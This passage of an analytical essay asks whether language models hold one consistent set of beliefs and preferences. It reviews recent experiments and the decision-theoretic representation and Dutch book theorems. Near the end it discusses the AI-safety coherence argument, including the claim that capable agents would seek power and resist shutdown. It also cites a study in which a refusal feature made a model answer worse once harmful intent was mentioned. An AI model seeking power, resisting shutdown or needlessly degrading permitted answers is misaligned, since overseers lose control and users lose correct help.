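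The models could produce better work, and the judges could recognise it. When Zhou and Ackerman told the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time, and the improvement was statistically clear in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped.

These results don't prove that the preferences have no motivating force. Even an agent that perfectly maximised expected utility would have no reason to work harder for a prize if it thought the sponsor almost certainly didn't exist. The models didn't ignore the prize altogether, because they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. But training against harmful requests could produce that reaction even if the models didn't believe the sponsor was real. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study in which models' preferences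 did predict their advice on donations and which requests they refused.

Stated preferences are also a poor guide to how language models play games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 15 standard tests of preferences about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment, then had them play three games in which these concerns conflicted. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played. The researchers also fitted a behavioural model to the play itself, allowing for short-sighted planning and careless choices so that they would not mistake errors for preferences. When fitted to one game, it was of some use in predicting play in the others. Some of the language models' priorities therefore carried over from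 game to game, though this may be partly because the prompts assigned each player a persona with particular priorities.

A model's explanation of even a single choice can differ from whatever guided that choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety and two other attributes. A formula with one weight per attribute predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices, but models named the attribute that the formula identified as most important only 61 per cent of the time. The formula's errors may explain some of the mismatches. The rest would resemble the case of Stalnaker's chess player, whose moves and advice draw on different beliefs.

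### A news article, a school essay and a vlog

Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities they measured in language models were robust to changes of wording, translation into other languages and the addition of irrelevant text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead varied the task, asking five models to make the same choices with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason about the task before answering.

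For 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the finer rankings within them varied substantially. The exchange rates between outcomes, calculated from a model's utilities, also shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If a model valued ten lives in one region as much as one life in another, a shift of that size would change the ten to about 25 or about four.

In a separate experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, including which had better "vibes" and which had the higher life expectancy. For each model and question, Trhlik and colleagues compared the answers between each pair of contexts. The answers differed significantly in 37 per cent of these comparisons, and in 31 per cent even on the two more factual questions, about life expectancy and democracy. All five models leaned more towards the Global South when writing a video script than on average.

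Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least sensitive, with 15. Mazeika and colleagues had found that larger models were more coherent. Both results could be true, because the earlier study measured consistency within a single setting and this one measured it across several. A more capable model may have firmer preferences within each context and also be more sensitive to changes in context.

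### What a hotel room is worth

A ranking can be perfectly consistent even when the numerical values behind it are not. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested those values in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a person's description of their own tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, flats and hotel rooms. In the first kind, they asked for the most that the person would pay for a particular item. In the second, they named two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

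Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay up to $220 for room X and $300 for room Y. If X costs $150 and Y costs $200, X is worth $70 more than its price and Y $100 more, so the price of Y could rise by $30 before the person stopped preferring it. If the model is asked how far that price could rise and answers $10, no pair of values for the two rooms fits all three answers. The best compromise values the rooms at about $227 and $293, and differs from each answer by about $7. Ford and colleagues calculated this smallest possible difference for whole sets of questions, averaging many answers to each so that random variation would mostly cancel out. They found large, persistent disagreements, particularly between the two kinds of question.

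These disagreements are compatible with the consistent rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found. In the example, both methods favour room Y, so a test that recorded only which room the model preferred would find no conflict. The test of dollar amounts also assumes that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price, which is reasonable for small sums but could fail for someone on a tight budget.

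More importantly, Mazeika and colleagues asked about the model's own preferences, whereas Ford and colleagues asked it to estimate someone else's. An inconsistent estimate of what a traveller would pay is a fault in the model's beliefs about the traveller. It would matter a great deal to a company building a booking assistant, but it is weak evidence about whether the assistant has one utility function.

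### Probabilities that don't add up

Researchers can test beliefs in a similar way by asking for probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about the next day's return on a share. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, each in a separate conversation. In one particularly bad case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction. The first two add to 0.7833, so the three answers cannot all come from one credence function.

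The researchers measured how far a set of answers was from the nearest consistent set:

$$\ell(p) = \min_{\pi} \max_i \left| (M\pi)_i - p_i \right|$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's stated probability for event $i$, $\pi$ is any probability distribution over the four ranges, and $M\pi$ lists the probabilities it gives the 14 events. In the example, raising the first two answers by about 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them consistent, so the score is 0.011. A bettor trading at the model's stated odds could guarantee a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

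The most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average score of 0.002, so moving each of its probabilities by a fifth of a percentage point would typically have been enough to make them consistent. The least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2, scored 0.199. A single credence function therefore approximates GPT-OSS-120B's answers to these simple questions very well, but Mistral Small 3.2's very poorly. Models with more consistent probabilities also tended to make more accurate forecasts.

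Andrews and Sarkar then examined GPT-OSS-120B more closely and found that its answers became less consistent when they added questions linking two shares or several days. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase the inconsistency roughly tenfold. In one of the worst, the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70 per cent. Such a remark may pull the model's estimates for both an event and its opposite towards 70 per cent, although the two should add up to 100 per cent. Randomness was not the main cause of the inconsistency, because 95 per cent of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

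When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton also became consistent when he put them together. But Lewis had stored beliefs about the street and the railway, while the model may have had no stored belief about tomorrow's return on an unnamed share. It may have made a new estimate for each question, with a slightly different error each time. Someone who judges the lengths of three planks by eye can also give figures that don't add up, without having several incompatible models of the planks.

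A model could also pass a test on a few events without having a single credence function. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks beliefs in pairs and warns that consistent pairs may not all fit one probability distribution. For example, a model might be certain that exactly one of Ann and Bob is at home, exactly one of Bob and Cal, and exactly one of Ann and Cal. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but not all three.

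### Several routes to one fact

A few researchers have looked inside deployed models to find out why they give contradictory answers. MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic reported in July 2025. Claude correctly answers that bananas are yellow and not red. The researchers found that one part of the model supplied the fact that bananas are yellow, and another part supplied the judgement that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. They had expected Claude to check both colour claims against the same information about bananas. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares a model that contradicts itself to a book with pizza recommended on one page and pasta on another, since it would make no sense to ask what the book really thinks.

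The banana experiment closely resembles Egan's story about Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child but recognises the name "Gretl" at once. Recalling a fact and judging a statement can depend on different mechanisms in people too. Unlike Lucille's two answers, though, Claude's two mechanisms agree about bananas. Having separate mechanisms makes contradictions possible but doesn't show how often they occur.

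Having several routes to a fact can also make a model more reliable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. This looks more like one piece of knowledge with several supports than several competing pieces.

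Other contradictions arise after a model has found the right information. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. They traced the drop to a feature associated with refusal, which kept parts of the network from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing the feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. This suggests that the model still had the same knowledge but a mechanism interfered with its use, though someone who saw only the answers might conclude that its beliefs about the world changed when it talked to dangerous people.

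### Why answers change with context

Random variation is the easiest explanation to rule out, because most of these inconsistencies are systematic. Andrews and Sarkar repeated their questions, Ford and colleagues averaged over many answers, and Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task had a much larger effect than rewording the prompt or changing the randomness setting.

Role-play clearly explains some of these shifts. Tak and colleagues found that a model primed with mild fear never chose to gamble, however good the odds. In one example of its reasoning, the model works out that the gamble is the better choice, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. Its estimate of the odds hasn't changed, and perhaps its values haven't either. When the researchers instead altered the model's internal activity to induce fear, the reasoning itself took on a fearful tone, and the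 effect on its choices was smaller and less reliable. Writing a vlog script also involves speaking as someone else, so role-play may explain part of the shift Trhlik and colleagues measured.

A model might instead have one utility function that takes context into account. People want umbrellas only when it rains, and nobody concludes that they have two sets of values. Similarly, a model that aims to produce suitable text might write one thing for a school essay and another for Reddit. Its utility function would be $U(x, c)$, where $x$ is the option and $c$ is the context. But such a function can fit any change in the model's choices between contexts, just as Egan's fragments can if a theorist adds one whenever it is convenient. It explains something only if a few features of the context, such as the audience, predict how the choices will change in untested contexts.

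This explanation is also less convincing for outcomes such as lives saved, because the number of lives a policy saves does not depend on whether someone describes it in an essay or a vlog. If a model cared about those lives, its exchange rates should stay about the same in both formats. They may shift because the fitted utilities describe which answer suits a prompt rather than which outcome the model would work to bring about. That would also explain why offering a model prizes from the top of its ranking did not improve its essays, although neither experiment tests the idea directly.

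The clearest sign that models' beliefs, and not just their values, vary with context comes from questions of fact. Models' answers about a country's life expectancy changed with the genre, and their answers about the stock market changed with the user's phone battery level, though neither detail affects the correct answer. A model could still have one stable belief and report it inconsistently. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need experiments like the one on harmful intent, in which they find the stored information and check whether it changes along with the answer.

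### When a language model ought to be coherent

All these tests count inconsistency as a failure, which assumes that the model ought to be consistent. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

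Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs in the full sense, even if it contains a world model, and that norms of coherence don't apply to it. They argue that beliefs are supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of such a model only have to help predict the text, whether or not they are true. The text is full of contradictions, because people contradict one another and themselves, and a model that reproduced them faithfully would be doing what its training rewarded.

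Further training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, a model's internal states gain the added function of representing the world correctly. Contradictory states are then defective, because they cannot all be correct. The same may be true of models that take in camera images or learn from text chosen for its truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Raters also reward answers for being helpful or well written, so truth may be the standard for some of a model's states but not others.

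Whether a theorem about a single credence function applies to a model depends on whether the model is coherent, not on whether it should be.

To measure how strongly a model believes a proposition $p$, Hofweber and colleagues use the probabilities it gives to different replies when someone asks whether $p$ is the case:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes" or "sure", and $ds(p)$ is the total for those that disagree. If a model gives 60 per cent to agreeing, 20 per cent to disagreeing and 20 per cent to avoiding the question, its credence in $p$ is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The definition doesn't guarantee consistency. If the same model is asked whether $p$ is false and gives 40 per cent each to agreeing and disagreeing, its credence in the opposite of $p$ is 0.5, so the two credences add up to 1.25 instead of 1.

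Hofweber and colleagues note that the method fails for a model that can lie, because its replies would no longer reveal what it believes. Role-play creates a similar problem. If the same question appears in a vlog script and in a news article, the formula may give two different credences in the same proposition, with nothing to determine which is the model's own.

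## What the theorems about utility and betting assume

Four results make up most of the mathematical case for describing an agent by one credence function and one utility function. Each assumes that the agent has a single set of outcomes, set of states, collection of propositions or list of betting prices. A fragmented agent may not have one, even if each of its fragments obeys every axiom.

Three of the four theorems are representation theorems. They show that an agent's choices fit certain functions, but the agent need not store those functions anywhere. They start from preferences, unlike the theorems that recover a transition function from an agent's success at goals.

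### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: one ranking of lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, from 1944, concerns *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Write $L \succsim M$ if the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as $M$, and $L \succ M$ if it strictly prefers $L$. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$, or both.
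- *Transitivity*: if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$.
- *Independence*: if $L \succ M$, then $pL + (1-p)N \succ pM + (1-p)N$ for any lottery $N$ and any $p$ between 0 and 1. Mixing the same thing into both options doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if $L \succ M \succ N$, then some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is better than $M$, and some other mixture is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

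$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \;\geq\; \sum_x M(x)\,u(x)$$

The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. To measure it, we can set the utility of a holiday at 1 and of getting nothing at 0. Someone who is indifferent between a bicycle and a 60 per cent chance of the holiday then gives the bicycle a utility of 0.6.

The probabilities in this theorem come from outside the agent. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) gives casino betting as the obvious example, since long-run frequencies fix the odds there. An agent with a badly fragmented picture of the world could still satisfy the axioms, as long as it accepted the stated odds and had a single ranking of the lotteries over a single set of outcomes.

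A compartmentalised agent may have more than one ranking. Suppose a commuter uses one set of beliefs to make choices at work and another at home. At work, the commuter thinks about how much time a bicycle would save, and values it as highly as a 60 per cent chance of a holiday. At home, the commuter thinks about how steep the road is, and values the bicycle only as highly as a 30 per cent chance. The commuter starts the day with a ticket that gives a 50 per cent chance of the holiday, swaps it at work for the bicycle, and that evening at home swaps the bicycle for a ticket that gives a 40 per cent chance. Each swap looked like an improvement at the time, but the final ticket is worse than the first by the standards of both work and home.

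The theorem still holds in each place, because the commuter's preferences satisfy all four axioms both at work, where the bicycle has a utility of 0.6, and at home, where it has a utility of 0.3. But no single utility function fits the commuter's choices over the whole day.

### Savage: one set of states

The statistician Leonard Savage's theorem, from 1954, derives the probabilities as well. It uses a set of *states*, which cover everything the agent is uncertain about, and a set of outcomes. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, explain this with Savage's own example. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

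| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage proved that if the agent's ranking of acts obeys seven axioms, exactly one probability function $P$ over the states fits it, along with a utility function $u$. When acts have finitely many possible outcomes,

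$$f \succsim g \iff \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\geq\; \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

Let $f_E h$ be the act that matches $f$ if event $E$ occurs and $h$ if it does not. In words and symbols, the axioms are:

- *P1*: the ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- *P2*, the sure-thing principle: only the states in which two acts differ affect their ranking. If $f_E h \succsim g_E h$, then $f_E k \succsim g_E k$ for any $k$.
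- *P3*: a better outcome is better whichever event it comes with. Unless the agent ignores $E$ as practically impossible, $x_E h \succsim y_E h$ exactly when $x \succsim y$.
- *P4*: the event on which the agent would rather bet does not depend on the prize. If $x \succ y$ and $x' \succ y'$, then $x_E y \succsim x_F y$ exactly when $x'_E y' \succsim x'_F y'$.
- *P5*: the agent strictly prefers some outcome to another.
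- *P6*: if $f \succ g$, the states can be divided so finely that changing either act on any one piece to a fixed outcome leaves the preference as it was.
- *P7*: a technical condition extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

P4 lets us say which events the agent thinks more likely. A compartmentalised agent could violate it if different prizes activated different fragments. For example, an agent might bet on rain when the prize is money and on sunshine when the prize is a holiday. But the most important unifying assumption comes before the axioms, in the use of a single set of states. Every act must have an outcome in every state, and one ranking must cover all the acts.

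Savage's proof demands a lot from an agent with a partial model. It requires, for each outcome, an act that produces it in every state, including one that yields a good six-egg omelette even when one of the six eggs is rotten. The agent has to rank this impossible act alongside the ordinary options. Gaifman and Liu prove that, for acts with finitely many outcomes, two such constant acts are enough if the agent isn't indifferent between them. They also show that the proof can drop Savage's requirement that the events include infinite combinations of other events. Their agent has to consider fewer constant acts than Savage's, but still needs a single set of states and a single ranking.

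### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage did not think that anyone could meet these conditions for life as a whole. According to Binmore, he called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a *small world*, a situation simple enough for people to work out in advance how they would respond to anything they might learn. They start with snap judgements and revise them until none conflict. Savage revised his own answers to a puzzle about gambles after the economist Maurice Allais showed that they were inconsistent.

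The axioms therefore describe someone who has already reconciled their judgements. Binmore questions whether consistency is always worth the sacrifice. Quantum theory and relativity are inconsistent where they overlap, but physicists keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, emphasises that people construct small worlds to make judgements. He treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy with a gambler in a game of pure chance, and how well the analogy fits may depend on the problem.

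A fragment of a compartmentalised agent resembles a small world, and Savage's theorem can hold inside it, but its results may not agree with those from a finer description, or *grand world*. Suppose someone gives dry weather a probability of 0.4, and a small world contains only outdoor prizes, such as a boat trip, each worth five times as much on a dry day as on a wet one. The expected value of a bet on dry weather is proportional to 0.4 × 5 = 2, and that of the same bet on wet weather to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. An observer who treated "a boat trip" as one outcome, equally valuable in any weather, would infer a probability of 2 / 2.6, or about 0.77, for dry weather.

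The choices would be consistent, so nothing in the small world would expose this mistake. To recover the 0.4, the observer would have to distinguish a boat trip in the sun from one in the rain. An experiment with indoor prizes might give a different probability, and the observer might then conclude that the person's beliefs were fragmented, when the only problem was that the prizes had been described too coarsely.

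*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends the theorem to an agent that divides the world differently in different contexts. Each context has its own states, outcomes and preferences, and six axioms guarantee that the agent maximises expected utility in each. Some of the axioms link the contexts. If storms and snow have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 in one context, then storms must still be twice as likely as snow in any other context that includes both. The utilities of shared outcomes must be the same up to a change of scale. There must also be enough events, such as sequences of coin tosses, that have the same probability in every context.

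Even with these links, one event can have two probabilities under two descriptions. In Dietrich's example, an agent finds it unlikely that country 1 will attack country 2, and equally unlikely that country 2 will attack country 1. In a context where the agent thinks only of "war", without considering who would start it, war seems likely. The two descriptions refer to the same event, and the agent's preferences between real options can reverse when the description changes.

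However, the theorem does not cover every compartmentalised agent. Dietrich's axioms imply that if two contexts have the same states, those states must have the same probabilities in both. An agent might have "rain" and "no rain" as its only states both at work and at home, but give rain a 70 per cent chance at work and a 40 per cent chance at home. It could still maximise expected utility in each place, but it would violate the axioms, so Dietrich's links between the two places would not hold.

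### Jeffrey and Bolker: one algebra of propositions

In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked on a theory that treats states, outcomes and acts alike as propositions. The agent ranks propositions by how much it would like them to be true. The propositions form an *algebra*, which means that if $A$ and $B$ belong to it, so do "not $A$", "$A$ and $B$" and "$A$ or $B$". The agent doesn't have to rank anything it considers impossible, so it can leave the miraculous omelette out of its ranking.

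The ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy an *averaging* axiom. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true and $A \succ B$, then

$$A \;\succ\; A \lor B \;\succ\; B$$

where $\lor$ means "or". If the agent is indifferent between $A$ and $B$, it is also indifferent between each of them and $A \lor B$. A further axiom, *impartiality*, provides a test of whether two propositions are equally likely. Take two incompatible propositions $A$ and $B$ that the agent likes equally, and a third, $C$, that rules out both and that it likes more or less than them. If $A \lor C \sim B \lor C$, where $\sim$ means indifference, then the same must hold for every other such $C$. The last requirements are continuity and an algebra rich enough that every proposition in it can be divided further.

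Bolker's theorem then provides a probability $P$ and a desirability $U$ that reproduce the ranking. For incompatible propositions,

$$U(A \lor B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Suppose a train arriving on time has a desirability of 10, a train arriving late has a desirability of 4, and the train is twice as likely to be late as on time. The proposition that the train will arrive at all then has a desirability of (10 + 2 × 4) / 3 = 6.

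If there is a limit to how good or how bad things can be, more than one probability function fits the agent's preference ordering, so the ordering does not settle what the agent believes. A single ordering is therefore weaker evidence of a single credence function here than in Savage's theory.

The theorems assume a single model by using one algebra of propositions, which must contain the conjunction of any two propositions the agent can consider. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton did not meet this condition. His two fragments could each have their own algebra, with consistent probabilities, and could agree completely about the belief they shared. But if Lewis was certain of everything in both fragments, then in a combined algebra something geometrically impossible would have to have a probability of 1.

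Jeffrey and Bolker's theory has one advantage for describing fragmented agents. Its propositions can be about the agent itself, so the agent can have a credence about which of its fragments will guide its next choice. Savage's theory doesn't allow such a credence, because its states exclude the agent's own acts.

### The Dutch book theorem: one list of prices

The Dutch book theorem deals with credences alone. Suppose an agent has a price $q(A)$ for every proposition $A$, and will buy or sell at that price a ticket worth 1 if $A$ is true and nothing otherwise. The prices obey the axioms of probability if

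$$q(A) \geq 0, \qquad q(\text{any logical truth}) = 1, \qquad q(A \lor B) = q(A) + q(B)$$

where $A$ and $B$ in the last condition are incompatible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets it out, if the prices break any of these axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices on which one side is certain to lose. Such a set is a *Dutch book*. A converse theorem, proved in 1955, shows that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss.

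The proof of the addition rule applies to $A$ and $B$ that can't both be true. If $q(A \lor B)$ is less than $q(A) + q(B)$, a bettor sells the agent separate tickets on $A$ and $B$ and buys from it a ticket on "$A$ or $B$". The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the bettor keeps the difference in price. If $q(A \lor B)$ is greater than $q(A) + q(B)$, the bettor reverses every trade.

The theorem assumes that each proposition has one price. Armendt (1993) states this assumption openly in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*. He argues that someone who rejects it is rejecting the idea of a degree of belief that guides action, rather than finding a mistake in the argument.

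The commuter shows what happens without it. Let $E$ be rain tomorrow. At work, the commuter gives $E$ a probability of 0.7 and pays 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains. At home, the commuter gives $E$ a probability of 0.4, so "no rain" has a probability of 0.6, and pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it stays dry:

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought at work | 1 | 0 |
| Ticket bought at home | 0 | 1 |
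| Total paid | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| Result | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The commuter has paid 1.30 for tickets that are certain to pay 1 in total. If the commuter's probability is $p$ at work and a lower $r$ at home, the loss is $p + (1 - r) - 1 = p - r$, which is the size of the disagreement. The bettor could make the same profit with one ticket by selling it to the commuter at work for 0.70 and buying it back at home for 0.40.

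In the usual textbook case, the fault is visible in a single list of prices. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that gives a proposition and its negation a probability of 0.51 each, and so pays 1.02 for two bets that together are certain to return 1. Neither of the commuter's lists has this fault, because the prices in each add up to 1. They are 0.70 and 0.30 at work, and 0.40 and 0.60 at home.

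Armendt's term for valuing the same thing in two ways at once is *divided-mind inconsistency*. He follows the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in 1926 and thought it absurd for a person's choice to depend on how someone presents the options. In this reading, the certain loss only illustrates a fault already in the agent's beliefs, which may be minor or worth tolerating. Still, not every Dutch book is evidence of a divided mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem is open to a Dutch book, because the theorem is a necessary truth, but may still value a bet on it in only one way.

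### What the exploiter needs

A bettor who met the commuter only at work could not make a certain profit, because the converse theorem applies to each fragment on its own. The bettor needs access to both fragments and has to know which is active where. A bettor who mixed up the fragments, selling the commuter the dry-weather ticket at work for 0.30 and the rain ticket at home for 0.40, would collect 0.70 and have to pay out 1 whatever the weather.

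The loss also depends on the commuter failing to reconcile the two bets. Remembering the first bet may not be enough to prevent it. Judged by the probability the commuter uses at home, the rain ticket was overpriced, but that money is already spent and the dry-weather ticket is still fairly priced at 0.60. The probability used at work makes the rain ticket fair and the dry-weather ticket overpriced. To avoid the loss, the commuter has to settle on one probability, as Lewis settled on one map of Princeton, or consider the two tickets together.

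*A Dutch book for group decision-making?* describes a related case in which the beliefs belong to different people. Before a light goes on, players wearing coloured hats would each pay $3 for a bet about the hats that pays $4 if it wins. Afterwards, at least one of them seems willing to sell the same bet for $2, which would give the bookmaker a certain $1. But the paper shows that a rational player would not volunteer to sell, whether they care about their own winnings or the group's. A difference in credences is therefore not always enough to guarantee the bookmaker a profit, because the price an agent will accept can depend on the circumstances of the offer.

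Finally, the betting arguments assume that someone who ought to pay $X$ for one bet and $Y$ for another ought to pay $X + Y$ for both, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the *package principle*. This can fail for ordinary reasons. A person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to make both, because losing both would mean walking home. Armendt replies that the reasons for refusing usually also cast doubt on the idea that a person's betting odds stay the same when the stakes double. If so, the problem is with using bets to measure belief, not specifically with adding them.

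In the two-fragment case, the agent never has to accept the package principle, because it never considers the package. It buys one ticket at work and the other at home, and their costs and payoffs add up regardless. But the agent has to care about money in both places, or its fragments would share no standard by which the day's trading was a loss.

An agent can also refuse to bet. Binmore calls it a very strong assumption that an agent will always take one side of any bet, and doubts that any financier has ever felt bound by it. A language model that trades through separate conversations would be easier to exploit than a person, because anyone can open two conversations with it and neither has to include a record of the other.

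An agent with a merely factored model is safe from this kind of trap. If it ignored the link between the two switches described earlier, it would price a ticket on both being on at 0.25, when the true probability is 0.4. It would lose an average of 0.15 on each ticket it sold, but its prices are consistent, and it could win on any one ticket. Binmore stresses that Savage's theory also requires consistency, not accuracy. The theorems can therefore hold in full for a partial or factored model without guaranteeing that the agent will do well.

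### The coherence argument

Writers on AI safety have often used these results to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007. It usually starts from the claim that an agent is liable to follow a *dominated strategy* unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about, and better in no such way. The next step is that a sufficiently capable agent will not follow dominated strategies, so it will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Many writers add that such an agent would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

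The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the starting claim. The three representation theorems do not mention dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem is about certain losses but constrains only credences, so an agent with consistent credences could still have preferences that fit no utility function. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

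Thornley mainly criticizes the assumption of completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. If they still have no preference, they have a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent this gap, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal, which represents indifference, or unequal, which represents a preference.

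An agent with a gap in its preferences could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley argues that it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar keeps the album. He proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan ahead. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published arguments that agents who violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms can be exploited, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

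One critic replied that every theorem has assumptions and that a plain-English summary need not list them all. The critic also offered a short theorem of the kind Thornley had said did not exist. Let $A(w, w')$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from world $w$ to world $w'$, and suppose that no round trip has a positive total price. If the agent would pay to move from $w_1$ to $w_2$ and from $w_2$ to $w_3$, then $A(w_3, w_1)$ must be negative, because otherwise the round trip would have a positive total price. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cyclic preferences, which is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move.

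The two largely agreed about the mathematics. The critic thought that people had already questioned completeness in different terms, and that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals at all. Thornley is right that completeness is an assumption and that the theorems' conclusions depend heavily on it. This matters more for what the theorems can predict than whether earlier writers made an error or left out a condition.

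### Two complete rankings

Thornley's agent has one incomplete ranking, whereas the commuter has two complete ones. At work, the commuter prefers the bicycle to a ticket if the ticket's chance of the holiday is below 60 per cent, and prefers the ticket if the chance is higher. At home, the threshold is 30 per cent. In either place, if the commuter finds two options equally good, a small improvement to one makes the commuter prefer it.

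A researcher who ignored the setting could easily mistake this for a gap. Offered a 45 per cent ticket, the commuter would sometimes choose the bicycle and sometimes the ticket, and raising the chance to 46 per cent would not change that. The researcher would have to compare the choices within each setting to see that neither had a gap.

Thornley's policy could protect the commuter, but only if the record of rejected options carried over from work to home. The commuter would then remember giving up the 50 per cent ticket and refuse the 40 per cent one. That would mean acting against a preference, because at home the commuter prefers the 40 per cent ticket to the bicycle. Thornley's proof that such conflicts never arise depends on a single transitive ranking. Someone who always ranked the 50 per cent ticket above the 40 per cent one, and the 40 per cent one above the bicycle, would not have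 taken the bicycle.

We can fit the commuter's choices into one ranking by treating "the bicycle, chosen at work" and "the bicycle, chosen at home" as different outcomes. Completeness then requires the commuter to rank those two outcomes against each other, but neither set of preferences does so. The relabelling turns two complete rankings into one incomplete ranking, so fragmentation can look like the problem Thornley describes.

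Even a perfect argument for completeness would therefore not be enough for the coherence argument, because it could show that each of an agent's rankings has no gaps without showing that the agent has only one ranking. Losses like the commuter's might lead an agent to merge its fragments over time, but none of the four theorems describes a process that would do this.

| Theorem | What has to be single | What survives without it |
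|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | The set of outcomes and the ranking of lotteries over them | A utility function for each fragment whose ranking obeys the axioms, with no guarantee against bad trades between fragments |
| Savage | The set of states and the ranking of acts over them | Probabilities and utilities for each small world, which agree with each other only under extra axioms |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | The algebra of propositions and the ranking of them | Probabilities and desirabilities on each fragment's own algebra, which may have no consistent combination |
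| Dutch book | The list of betting prices | Protection from certain loss within each consistent fragment, but not against a bettor who can reach several |

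## Theorems that derive a world model from success at goals

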